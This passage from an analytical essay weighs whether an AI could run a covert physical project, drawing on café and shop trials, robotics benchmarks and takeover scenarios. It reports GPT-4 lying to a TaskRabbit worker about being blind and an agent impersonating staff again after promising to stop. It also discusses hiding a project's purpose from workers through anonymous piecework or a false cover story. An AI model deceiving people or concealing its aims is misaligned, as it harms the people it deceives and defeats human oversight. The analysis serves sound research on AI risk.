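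The first dismissal at Andon Market, reported in headlines as an AI firing a human, shows how easily an agent gets too much credit. According to Stan, Luna had written an attendance policy, forgotten about it and let one employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended letting the employee go, and humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson admitted that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

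The people in the right-hand column also used their own judgement about what the AI asked them to do. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist. He calls Luna a "decent manager", but when it asks him to look for something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request so as not to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up, but he leaves it where it is.

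### Hiring as a substitute for a body

The idea that an AI could hire people became famous in 2023, when testers at the organisation now called METR examined GPT-4 before its release. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely said it had a vision impairment.

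The testers suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website on GPT-4's behalf, though people often retell the episode as one in which the model thought of hiring someone and did it. GPT-4 wrote its side of the conversation, including the lie. That took real ability, but much less than finding a worker, paying for the job and checking the result would have.

By 2026, Mona could do much more of this. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, it advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed and rejected applicants with doctorates and engineering careers because they lacked experience with coffee. At first it invited candidates to meet it at the café, even though it has no body. It then switched to telephone interviews and hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack, often messaging them in the middle of the night.

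In 2026, marketplaces also appeared where agents can post jobs for people directly, which removes some of the work that GPT-4's testers did by hand. The number of people signed up for such a site is a poor measure of its usefulness, because signing up is easy. A better measure would be the share of jobs that someone completed and the agent accepted, preferably with a separate count of jobs that a human had posted through an agent as a joke or an advertisement.

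Volunteers can also do physical work for an AI. In AI Digest's AI Village, several models each have a computer and share a group chat, and the organisers set them a common goal. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Their next goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story and got 23 people to come to a park in San Francisco, but they needed a human volunteer to host the event. The guests knew that AI agents had invited them, which was presumably why many of them came. Customers at Andon's café similarly enjoy talking to Mona because it is an AI. A covert project couldn't attract people this way without revealing that an AI was involved.

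To hire somebody for a physical job, an agent has to describe the job, pay for it and check the result. Language models are good at writing descriptions, and an agent can pay with a company card. Checking the result is hardest for an agent that sees the world through photographs, as Luna's trouble with the electrical cover shows.

A good worker can make up for this, but only if they understand the job. The baristas stopped Mona from cooking eggs in the wrong oven because they knew what the eggs were for and what the oven would do to them. If an agent hires a stranger to put a sealed crate in a storage unit and tells them nothing else, the stranger can't tell if it is the wrong crate. Unlike an honest café, a covert project has to choose between telling its workers the purpose and losing most of the benefit of their common sense. Splitting the work into small anonymous jobs protects the secret,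 but it leads to errors that nobody on the spot can recognise.

Giving workers a false but coherent purpose would solve part of the problem. If they believe they are fitting out an ordinary workshop, they can still correct mistakes that would matter in one, but they would miss mistakes that matter only to the real purpose.

### Loyalty and piecework

Some sceptics think an AI would fail with people because it would lack the personal qualities that inspire loyalty. They argue that Napoleon and Genghis Khan succeeded less through cleverness than because people followed them for their presence, speeches and past achievements, and it is hard to see how a voice on the telephone could inspire the same devotion. An AI could use a human front man, but it would then depend on him to keep everybody else loyal. It could pay people, but governments can freeze money. It is also unclear where an AI would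 have learned to manage people, since humans need years of practice and many intelligent ones never become good at it.

The last of these points looks weaker now. Luna and Mona both hired staff and manage them day to day, and Carson thinks Luna does it decently. Whether an AI can win devotion is harder to test, but the AI Village's agents did persuade people to give money to charity, which is a real decision with a cost.

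A donation is a single act, though, and is weak evidence of whether the donor would do anything difficult for the same AI six months later. The donors were also giving to a cause, and persuading someone to support a charity may be much easier than persuading them to sign a lease for a company they have never heard of.

But the comparison with Napoleon holds only if the AI needs an army. A covert project mostly needs electricians, drivers and cleaners, who can do their jobs without being devoted to the customer. Workers on ordinary wages are reliable enough for a great deal of physical work.

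At Andon's businesses, an AI manager won its employees' goodwill, but not always the punctuality expected of loyal followers. Workers praised Luna for being generous with days off, and it answered messages about lateness with reassuring jokes, but one worker still felt free to arrive late for shifts. The shop stayed open anyway, but such lateness would do more harm to a project in which one late delivery spoils a month's work.

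Andon Labs legally employs everybody at the shop and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The workers could look up the company, visit its founders and complain to them. People who accept an AI boss under those conditions might not work for an employer they know only by an email address. The trials therefore show only that people will take orders from an AI within a normal company.

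A few roles can't be split into small, separate jobs. Someone has to hold the keys, sign for hazardous goods and talk to an inspector who arrives unannounced. These people learn a lot about the project and could end it by telling someone. The sceptics' argument is strongest for them, and none of the trials provides evidence against it. Enough money might keep them quiet, and so might a shared aim, if the agent is working for a criminal or political group whose members are already loyal to one another. An AI without human allies would have to build that trust from scratch.

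### What still requires a legal person

An AI can't own property or make a contract in its own name, and nobody can sue it or send it to prison. Banks, landlords and authorities therefore want to deal with a person or a registered company. Republic World reports that Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. Licences and leases exist partly to establish who is responsible in such cases.

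Mona met this obstacle almost at once. Much of Swedish business depends on BankID, a digital identity that belongs to a particular person. According to tportal, Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts but had to ask people for help registering the business and filing taxes. Its application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

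Mona did worse with the alcohol licence. It wrote to officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee who had not written the message. When its owners told it to stop, it promised to, but then sent another message under a different colleague's name. A plain-language instruction evidently wasn't enough to keep the agent from impersonating people. But the owners noticed both times, and the impersonation gave Mona no new legal standing.

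Legal obligations also continue after the papers are signed. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times in San Francisco because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it themselves. People in Swedish workplaces disapprove of late-night messages like Mona's. A human employer who broke such rules would risk a complaint, and an official would then want to speak to somebody responsible.

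The legal barriers to running a business, including the lease, the bank account, the payroll, the tax return and each licence, depend heavily on one another. Once a company exists and a willing person represents it, that person can open the account, sign the lease, employ the staff and leave nearly all the daily decisions to an agent. At Andon Market, one start-up signed the lease, supplied the company card and employed the staff. An accomplice therefore solves most of an agent's legal problem from the start. An agent acting alone has to find someone who will accept the debts, the liability and the risk of prosecution for a business whose real manager they may never have met, and that person has strong reasons to ask what the business is for.

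## Controlling robots and other machines

Anyone who works on a covert project might ask what it is for, so an AI would have a strong reason to use machines instead of hired workers. Machines do much of the world's physical work, but mostly by repeating movements an engineer set up in advance. A hidden workshop would also require unpacking deliveries, fitting pipes and mopping up spills, and in these jobs the objects are in a slightly different place each time.

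### Why skill with language doesn't carry over to movement

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because evolution had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills feel effortless because people aren't aware of the work their brains do. People don't write that work down, so a model's training text contains plenty of recipes but very little about how hard to grip an egg.

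A robot also has to react in time. A glass that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, often before a large language model has finished its first sentence.

A gripper in mid-air can be a millimetre out of position without harm, but the same error can matter once it touches something rigid. The force on the object is then roughly the stiffness of the contact times the distance the gripper pushes in. If the stiffness is 50 newtons per millimetre, a one-millimetre error adds 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg sack. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface, which are extremely hard to measure.

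Some mistakes also can't be undone. A robot that misses its grip can try again, but not if it has smashed the flask. Permanent failures have the same effect as the unnoticed ones in the 2,000-hour project. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, a share d of the failures is permanent and the robot retries after the rest, its chance of eventually completing the step is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

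The table below uses p = 74.2 percent. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind reported this rate in July 2026 for picking up and placing objects with a two-armed robot.

| Share of failures that are permanent | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | practically zero |
| 10% | 71% | 3% |
| 1% | 97% | 71% |

The same robot could therefore be useful for sorting towels and hopeless with glassware.

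### From an instruction to a motor

ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, receives the instruction to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. Many current systems divide a job like this into three stages:

1. A language model that can also process images acts as the planner. It breaks the instruction into sub-tasks, such as picking up the can and walking to the shelf, and passes them on one at a time.
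2. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes the current sub-task and the camera images and produces the next short stretch of movement, as target positions for the joints and fingers. Apollo 2's hand alone has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 independent ways to move.
3. A fast controller turns the targets into motor commands. It compares the sensor readings with the targets, typically hundreds of times a second, and corrects the difference.

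The division lets a slow model plan while a fast program keeps the robot steady. The need for speed still limits the choice of planner. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, note that the robot maker Figure used a planner with only 7 billion parameters. They thought the VLA, not the planner, limited demonstrations such as folding clothes.

A planner fails when it misjudges the situation, so Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, has to recognise how far a task has progressed. In the company's tests, reported by Innovation Post, it placed a task's progress in the correct one of five bands 57.4 percent of the time. It was better at spotting when an action should stop, scoring 91.3 percent. Its average timing error was 0.96 seconds, which is acceptable for wiping a table but too long for pouring acid.

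The vision-language-action model (VLA) fails mostly when the robot makes contact with objects. With one type of robotic hand, Google DeepMind's model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, probably because it had to line up the thread first.

Controllers are the most mature part, but they carry out wrong commands as precisely as right ones. In an Anthropic experiment, a team told a robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot just in time.

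### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learn from text that people had written for other reasons. Robot models need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and hardly anyone had recorded that. To illustrate the difference, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model.

The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 give a similar figure. Assuming 0.75 words per token and a reader who gets through 240 words a minute without ever stopping,

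15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 89,000 years.

The largest comparable robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in slightly less than a year. They used teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through every movement by remote control. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's training dataset would take 100,000 years to collect.

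The rate is unlikely to stay the same, so the figure is more useful as a measure of the gap's size than as a forecast. The gap would close in about 17 years if the total doubled every year, and in five if it grew tenfold every year. Nobody knows whether robots need that much data. They may need less because a VLA built on a language model already has some information about what a towel is, but they may need more because an hour of folding towels contains much less variety than an hour of reading.

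Simulation could supply unlimited data, and Goldberg agrees that it works well for flying, walking and backflips. But it is unreliable for handling objects, because small errors in modelling friction and contact produce movements that look right in simulation but fail when a real robot hand tries them.

Internet video is another possible source of training data. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, while Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 150 billion minutes comes to about 285,000 years. Either amount would fill much of the gap, but flat video doesn't show forces or precise movements in three dimensions. Goldberg didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. A result from September 2026 suggests that recordings of people may be more useful than he thought. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a Figure robot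 model trained first on a large dataset of human behaviour completed 56 percent of household trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained the same way without that dataset.

Goldberg prefers data from working robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, about five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. If they all ran around the clock, they would produce almost 100,000 years of movement data every week. Companies save little of it, and data from an arm that repeats the same weld all day is of little use for training a general model. Goldberg therefore recommends starting with jobs where only the objects vary. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its robots combine learned models with conventional engineering,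 which makes them reliable enough to sell before they have much data.

Roboticists disagree about how long this will take. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang believe training on more data will give us humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. Goldberg expects the data-driven approach to prevail eventually, as Sutton's essay suggests, but not that soon.

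A scaling law for robots would help to settle the question. Researchers have found power laws for a few individual skills, with success in new places rising predictably as the training data covers more rooms and objects, but no accepted law covers robots in general. Text prediction has a common measure, the loss, whereas Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that each robotics team uses its own test conditions and definition of success. Figure's comparison shows that one dataset helped a great deal, but it has only two data points, too few to establish a scaling law.

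### Butter-Bench: testing the planner

Andon Labs designed Butter-Bench to test the planner alone. The robot was a small wheeled platform without arms, so it needed no VLA, and standard navigation software drove it. A language model received photographs and a map, and chose one action at a time, such as driving to a point or sending a message.

The job was to find a package of butter by the entrance, take it to someone and wait until they had picked it up. Each model attempted the whole job five times, and each of five parts of it five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand.

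| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Whole job | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

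The ranking of the models means little, because the top two were only one success apart in 30 attempts. The gap between the models and the humans is far too large to be luck. Some of the models' successes also involved more luck than they appear to. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and Sharrock and colleagues think Opus 4.1 passed the route test only because its robot drifted around a corner.

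Extra training for robotics didn't help. Gemini ER 1.5, the forerunner of the planner described above, averaged 27 percent, well below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. One model spotted some stairs, tried to warn the staff about them, moved closer to take a photograph and drove off the edge.

Butter-Bench is valuable because its designers weren't selling any of the models or the robot it tested. But all the models date from 2025, and planners have improved a lot since then, so the 40 percent is a poor estimate for Astra or its contemporaries.

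### Project Fetch: connecting to an unfamiliar machine

*Project Fetch* (2025) shows how quickly such results can go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, who had little experience with robots, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to make a commercial robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally without human steering.

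The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage came in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball autonomously. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't measure the size of the benefit precisely.

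Anthropic had also tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but the model got stuck on the connection. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated most of the programming tasks with Opus 4.7 (*Project Fetch*, 2026). A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands.

| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
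| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. People steering by hand succeeded after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

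The robot dog came with software for walking and balancing, so Opus 4.7 didn't have to solve the fast control problem. A covert project could often avoid that problem too, because many useful machines come with their own controllers. Connecting to an unfamiliar machine can also be an obstacle. The team without Claude still hadn't connected to the robot by the lunch break, and many amateurs would probably have given up.

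### Unfamiliar homes and objects in 2026

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) presented a VLA from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence. A second model generates pictures of what each intermediate step should look like, and π0.7 uses them as goals (The Decoder, *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*). π0.7 folded T-shirts on an industrial robot with 80 percent success, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. According to Physical Intelligence, experienced human operators do about as well when they first try the task with the same robot.

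π0.7 also had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5 percent without detailed instructions and 95 percent when a person guided it through each step. The Decoder doubts how new this task was, because the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside.

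The jump from 5 to 95 percent matters for an AI without human helpers because the guidance was in words, which a language model can write. But the person giving it could see what had gone wrong and rephrase the instruction, and the planners in Butter-Bench were weak at this. π0.7 couldn't carry out a long job, such as making toast, from a single command.

Figure's trials are closer to ordinary work. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in, and a trial counted only if they finished the whole task. They had already practised these tasks elsewhere.

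Google DeepMind reports success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 that vary widely with the task. Apollo picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts but from the floor in only 45.7 percent, and it closed a rubbish bag in 44 percent. With simple grippers on a pair of fixed arms, the model succeeded in 89.6 percent of attempts at precise insertion. Fixed arms don't have to balance, and a two-fingered gripper can fail in far fewer ways than a hand. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor with better dexterity and reliability.

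The companies ran all of these tests on their own products, and no outsider has confirmed the results. They are still more informative than a video of one successful attempt because they include the failures. But without a shared test, nobody can tell whether Figure's 56 percent is better than Physical Intelligence's 80 percent.

### Robots in service

Factories had about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year. China accounted for 59 percent of the new robots. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59 percent of new robots worldwide handle materials or load machines, and another 16 percent weld or solder. These robots can work for hours without anyone steering them because engineers have arranged the parts, fences and movements around the job.

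Robots outside factories are fewer and do simpler work. Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, a press release from the same federation, reports almost 250,000 sales in 2025 from a sample of suppliers. Nearly half were for transport and logistics. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold, and most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need teleoperation. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* reports that many buyers wanted them for collecting training data rather than for productive work. Steinhardt's scenario of a backdoor in hundreds of millions of capable household robots would require far more robots than these sales figures show.

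The best-documented job done by a humanoid robot is at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, a robot made by the company Figure placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's mobile network for the robot.

Even very reliable robots need human help. Goldberg writes that Ambi's package-sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour. If the company's 22 years of data are running time, the machines sort about 520 packages an hour. Three drops an hour would then mean a success rate above 99 percent, but someone would still have to help every twenty minutes. Waymo's robot taxis also rely on remote operators in unfamiliar situations, and the makers of NEO, a $20,000 household robot, offer remote expert supervision for difficult chores. Remote supervision would be a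 problem for a covert project, because the expert may see the room through the robot's cameras.

### Which hired hands machines could replace

Machines that already accept digital instructions would be the easiest for an AI to use. Computer-controlled milling machines, 3D printers, pumps and automated laboratory equipment have their own fast controllers and work on material in a known position. An AI in late 2026 could probably program such machines and run them for long stretches. Someone would still have to clamp the metal, replace broken cutters and remove finished parts.

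Repetitive handling comes next. Once a person has installed the equipment and cleared the space, a fixed arm can move identical crates and a wheeled robot can carry them across a flat floor. Suitable control models are becoming easier to get. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers adapt the company's latest models to their own robots and run them over the internet. Anyone can download two of the company's earlier models.

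Varied work in an ordinary room is much further off. At Google DeepMind's 74.2 percent success rate, a robot making 500 attempts a day to move objects would fail about 129 times. If most of those failures were harmless, the robot might still be useful in a warehouse, where it could work slowly overnight. Plumbing, wiring and repairs will probably take longest, because they involve cramped spaces and unfamiliar faults, and a bad pipe joint can flood the building.

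A general AI with a budget could probably use machines to reduce its need for labourers, but it would probably still need people on site. If machines and one technician replaced ten workers, nine fewer people could expose the project. But the technician would have to know the site well enough to repair everything in it, so would be very hard to fool about its purpose.

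## Experiments, materials and practical know-how

Even a technician with good machines can only make what somebody knows how to make, and learning how to make something new usually takes experiments. The sceptics' fourth premise was that thinking harder doesn't make experiments, or other physical work, much faster.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, gave this argument its name in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In the scenario he quotes, the AI solves protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives a parcel of proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

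Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Somebody has to do experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles. A simulation can run faster than the real process, but someone has to check it against the real process, which still runs at its normal speed. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and denied only that the results would be instant.

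Faster thought does little by itself to speed up physical development, as an invented example shows. Suppose a device needs 20 rounds of development, each with one day of thinking and nine days of ordering parts, building, waiting and measuring. An AI that thinks instantly would shorten each round by only a tenth. However, better thought may reduce the number of rounds, and better methods may shorten the physical work.

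| | Rounds | Days per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human designer | 20 | 10 | 200 days |
| Instant thinking | 20 | 9 | 180 days |
| Instant thinking and better-chosen experiments | 10 | 9 | 90 days |
| The same, with physical work a third faster | 10 | 6 | 60 days |

Thinking faster saves the least time here. Most of the savings come from running fewer rounds and finding out how much of the nine days is necessary.

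One step of the scenario Kelly mocked has partly come true. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins, earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It has replaced a great deal of laboratory work, but it learned from earlier experiments done by people. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, AlphaFold owes its strength to specialised data that took decades to collect.

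### Fighter jets and small workshops

Later sceptics extended Kelly's argument from science to manufacturing, pointing out that a new technology requires precision machinery, particular raw materials, repeated tests and skills that people acquire only by making it. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. A semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and turning a chip design into a product takes years. Secrecy would make all this harder, because the project would also have to hide its equipment, materials and experts.

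The same sceptics doubted that extra researchers would help much. Scientists publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet progress hasn't obviously accelerated. If extra researchers do help little, a million AI researchers might achieve less than expected.

Fighter jets and chip plants are a poor guide to what a small project would need. A fighter has to be safe for its pilot, a match for rival aircraft and cheap enough to build by the hundred, whereas a hidden workshop may need only one machine that works most of the time. An AI would need its own chip plant only if it had to survive without human industry, as in RAND's extinction scenarios. Otherwise it could buy or rent chips.

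A covert project might not need to invent anything. Every part of a hidden server farm is a commercial product with a manual, and its manufacturer did the experiments years ago. The project would only have to buy, install and repair these parts, so the F-35 example is irrelevant and the main difficulties are finding money, suppliers and staff. This seems to me the strongest reply to the sceptics, but it applies only to projects that can be done with existing products.

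Defenders of the takeover scenarios also reply that an AI with many new technologies to choose from needs only one that it can develop mostly by thought instead of experiment. That may be true, but the AI would have to know in advance which one, and finding out might itself take experiments.

### How much evidence a stronger mind needs

*Think Twice* (2013) is a long reply to Kelly, and much of it is about how little information a sufficiently intelligent agent needs. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew one until 1783. In a face recognition study, half the participants identified Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains only about 168 bits.

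The balloon is a good example of an idea people could have had much earlier, though its inventor would still have had to find a fabric that held the air. Napoleon's portrait is less convincing because the participants already knew what he looked like, so they only needed the 168 bits to pick him out from the people they knew. Discovering something new is more like describing a stranger's face from those pixels.

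Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has claimed that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than humans need. A reader of Understanding AI quotes an extreme version, in which a superintelligence might guess general relativity from one video frame showing "the statics of a bent blade of grass". The idea has some merit, because Newton's theory requires gravity to act instantly over any distance, and thought experiments alone can make that look suspicious. But many theories are compatible with a bent blade of grass, and anyone who wants to build on the guess has to find out whether it is right.

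Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments an AI needs, but only up to a limit. Suppose an AI has 1,024 possible designs, of which exactly one works, and no reason to prefer any of them. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. If the AI can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining designs, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This supports the suggestion in *Think Twice* that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. But ten is also the fewest yes-or-no tests that can guarantee an answer. To do better, the AI would have to use existing data to reject some designs before testing them.

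*Think Twice* also lists ways to speed up the experiments themselves: running each one faster, using less material, choosing them better and doing many in parallel. One automated machine carried out 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It could test all 1,024 designs in a single round.

Parallel testing therefore answers Kelly's objection fairly well when the AI can list the candidates beforehand. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and using 1,536 wells at once doesn't speed up a cell that divides once a day. It also suits a covert project badly, because the warehouses of laboratory robots that the essay imagines would be much harder to explain to a landlord than one workbench.

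The essay's historical example shows the same trade-off. In the six years of the Second World War, governments and scientists produced radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons, and the essay's guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicists' insights were useful only because a government mobilised vast resources to enrich uranium, and a hidden AI would have the insights but no government to do this.

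In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further than *Think Twice*. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Understanding AI finds a tension between this claim and the book's account of why AI is hard to control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training, like evolution, produces results that nobody can predict in detail, however clever they are. Evolution also produced living cells, so an AI redesigning them should often be surprised too. It could keep testing until something worked, but that would require slow experiments.

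### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of what a superintelligence could do is a newer version of the scenario that Kelly quoted. The AI orders proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular factory, which builds better ones and eventually tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on the AI's abilities, so a flaw in this route wouldn't refute his wider claim.

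titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined how far real research had got towards such machines. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. The closest attempt was a collaboration that began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial molecular factories by 2030. Its first task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tiny tool and then take the tool away.

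At that scale a tool can't simply release atoms, because they are chemically bonded to it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In one of the collaboration's simulations, the atoms tended to come away with the tool, and the better of two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed that this design worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools would also have stuck to one another if they touched.

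Only one team in the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, did experiments, and it abandoned diamond after ten months. Apparently only one research group had ever seen the atoms on the diamond surface involved, so the experimenters couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. None of the careful calculations about the tool had revealed that problem.

titotal also doubted that computation could replace the missing experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics are far too hard to solve exactly for systems of this size, and a good approximate simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. At the pace of research in 2023, he guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

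Some readers objected that titotal had shown how hard the problem was for human researchers, which says little about a superintelligence. If nobody was looking for the AI, it could wait weeks for a simulation. It might also use modified living cells, and titotal thought that machines based on DNA were more promising, since bacteria already exist. Another reader answered that people whose favourite example is undermined should become at least a little less confident in the conclusion it supported. That seems right, especially if they had picked the example as one of the clearest.

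The collaboration was far smaller than the F-35 programme, and after about a decade it still hadn't placed its first atoms on diamond. A small project can therefore be very slow if it depends on science that nobody has done yet.

### Tacit knowledge

Sometimes a newcomer can't do the work even when the science is settled, because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. A baker can tell from the feel of dough when to stop kneading, and a biologist can tell by looking whether cells are healthy. People write little of this down, so a model may be able to list every step of a job but not describe the signs that it is going wrong.

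*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether a model's knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Half had the internet without AI, and half had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, without a teacher, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, so the result interests people who worry about biological weapons.

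| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core sequence is one person, which is too small to be evidence of an effect. The cell culture result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner, and on the other tasks they tended to get further before they failed.

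Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with AI being slightly harmful, useless or quite helpful. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times out of three.

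The trial shows why knowing the answer may not be enough. Models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it came to think it would be more useful.

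Tacit knowledge was also a smaller obstacle than expected in one task. More than half of the group without AI learned to keep cells alive, a skill biologists traditionally learn from a mentor.

These results are a poor estimate of what AI can do in late 2026. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only partway through, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst case. The beginners also decided when to ask for help and what to ask. In an AI-run project, the agent could demand a photograph after every step, but nobody has tested whether that would help.

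In other ways the trial was easier than a covert project, because the organisers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a working whole. A project with money could avoid much of the problem by hiring somebody who already had the skill, but that person, like the technician at an automated site, would be hard to deceive.

### When models direct the experiments

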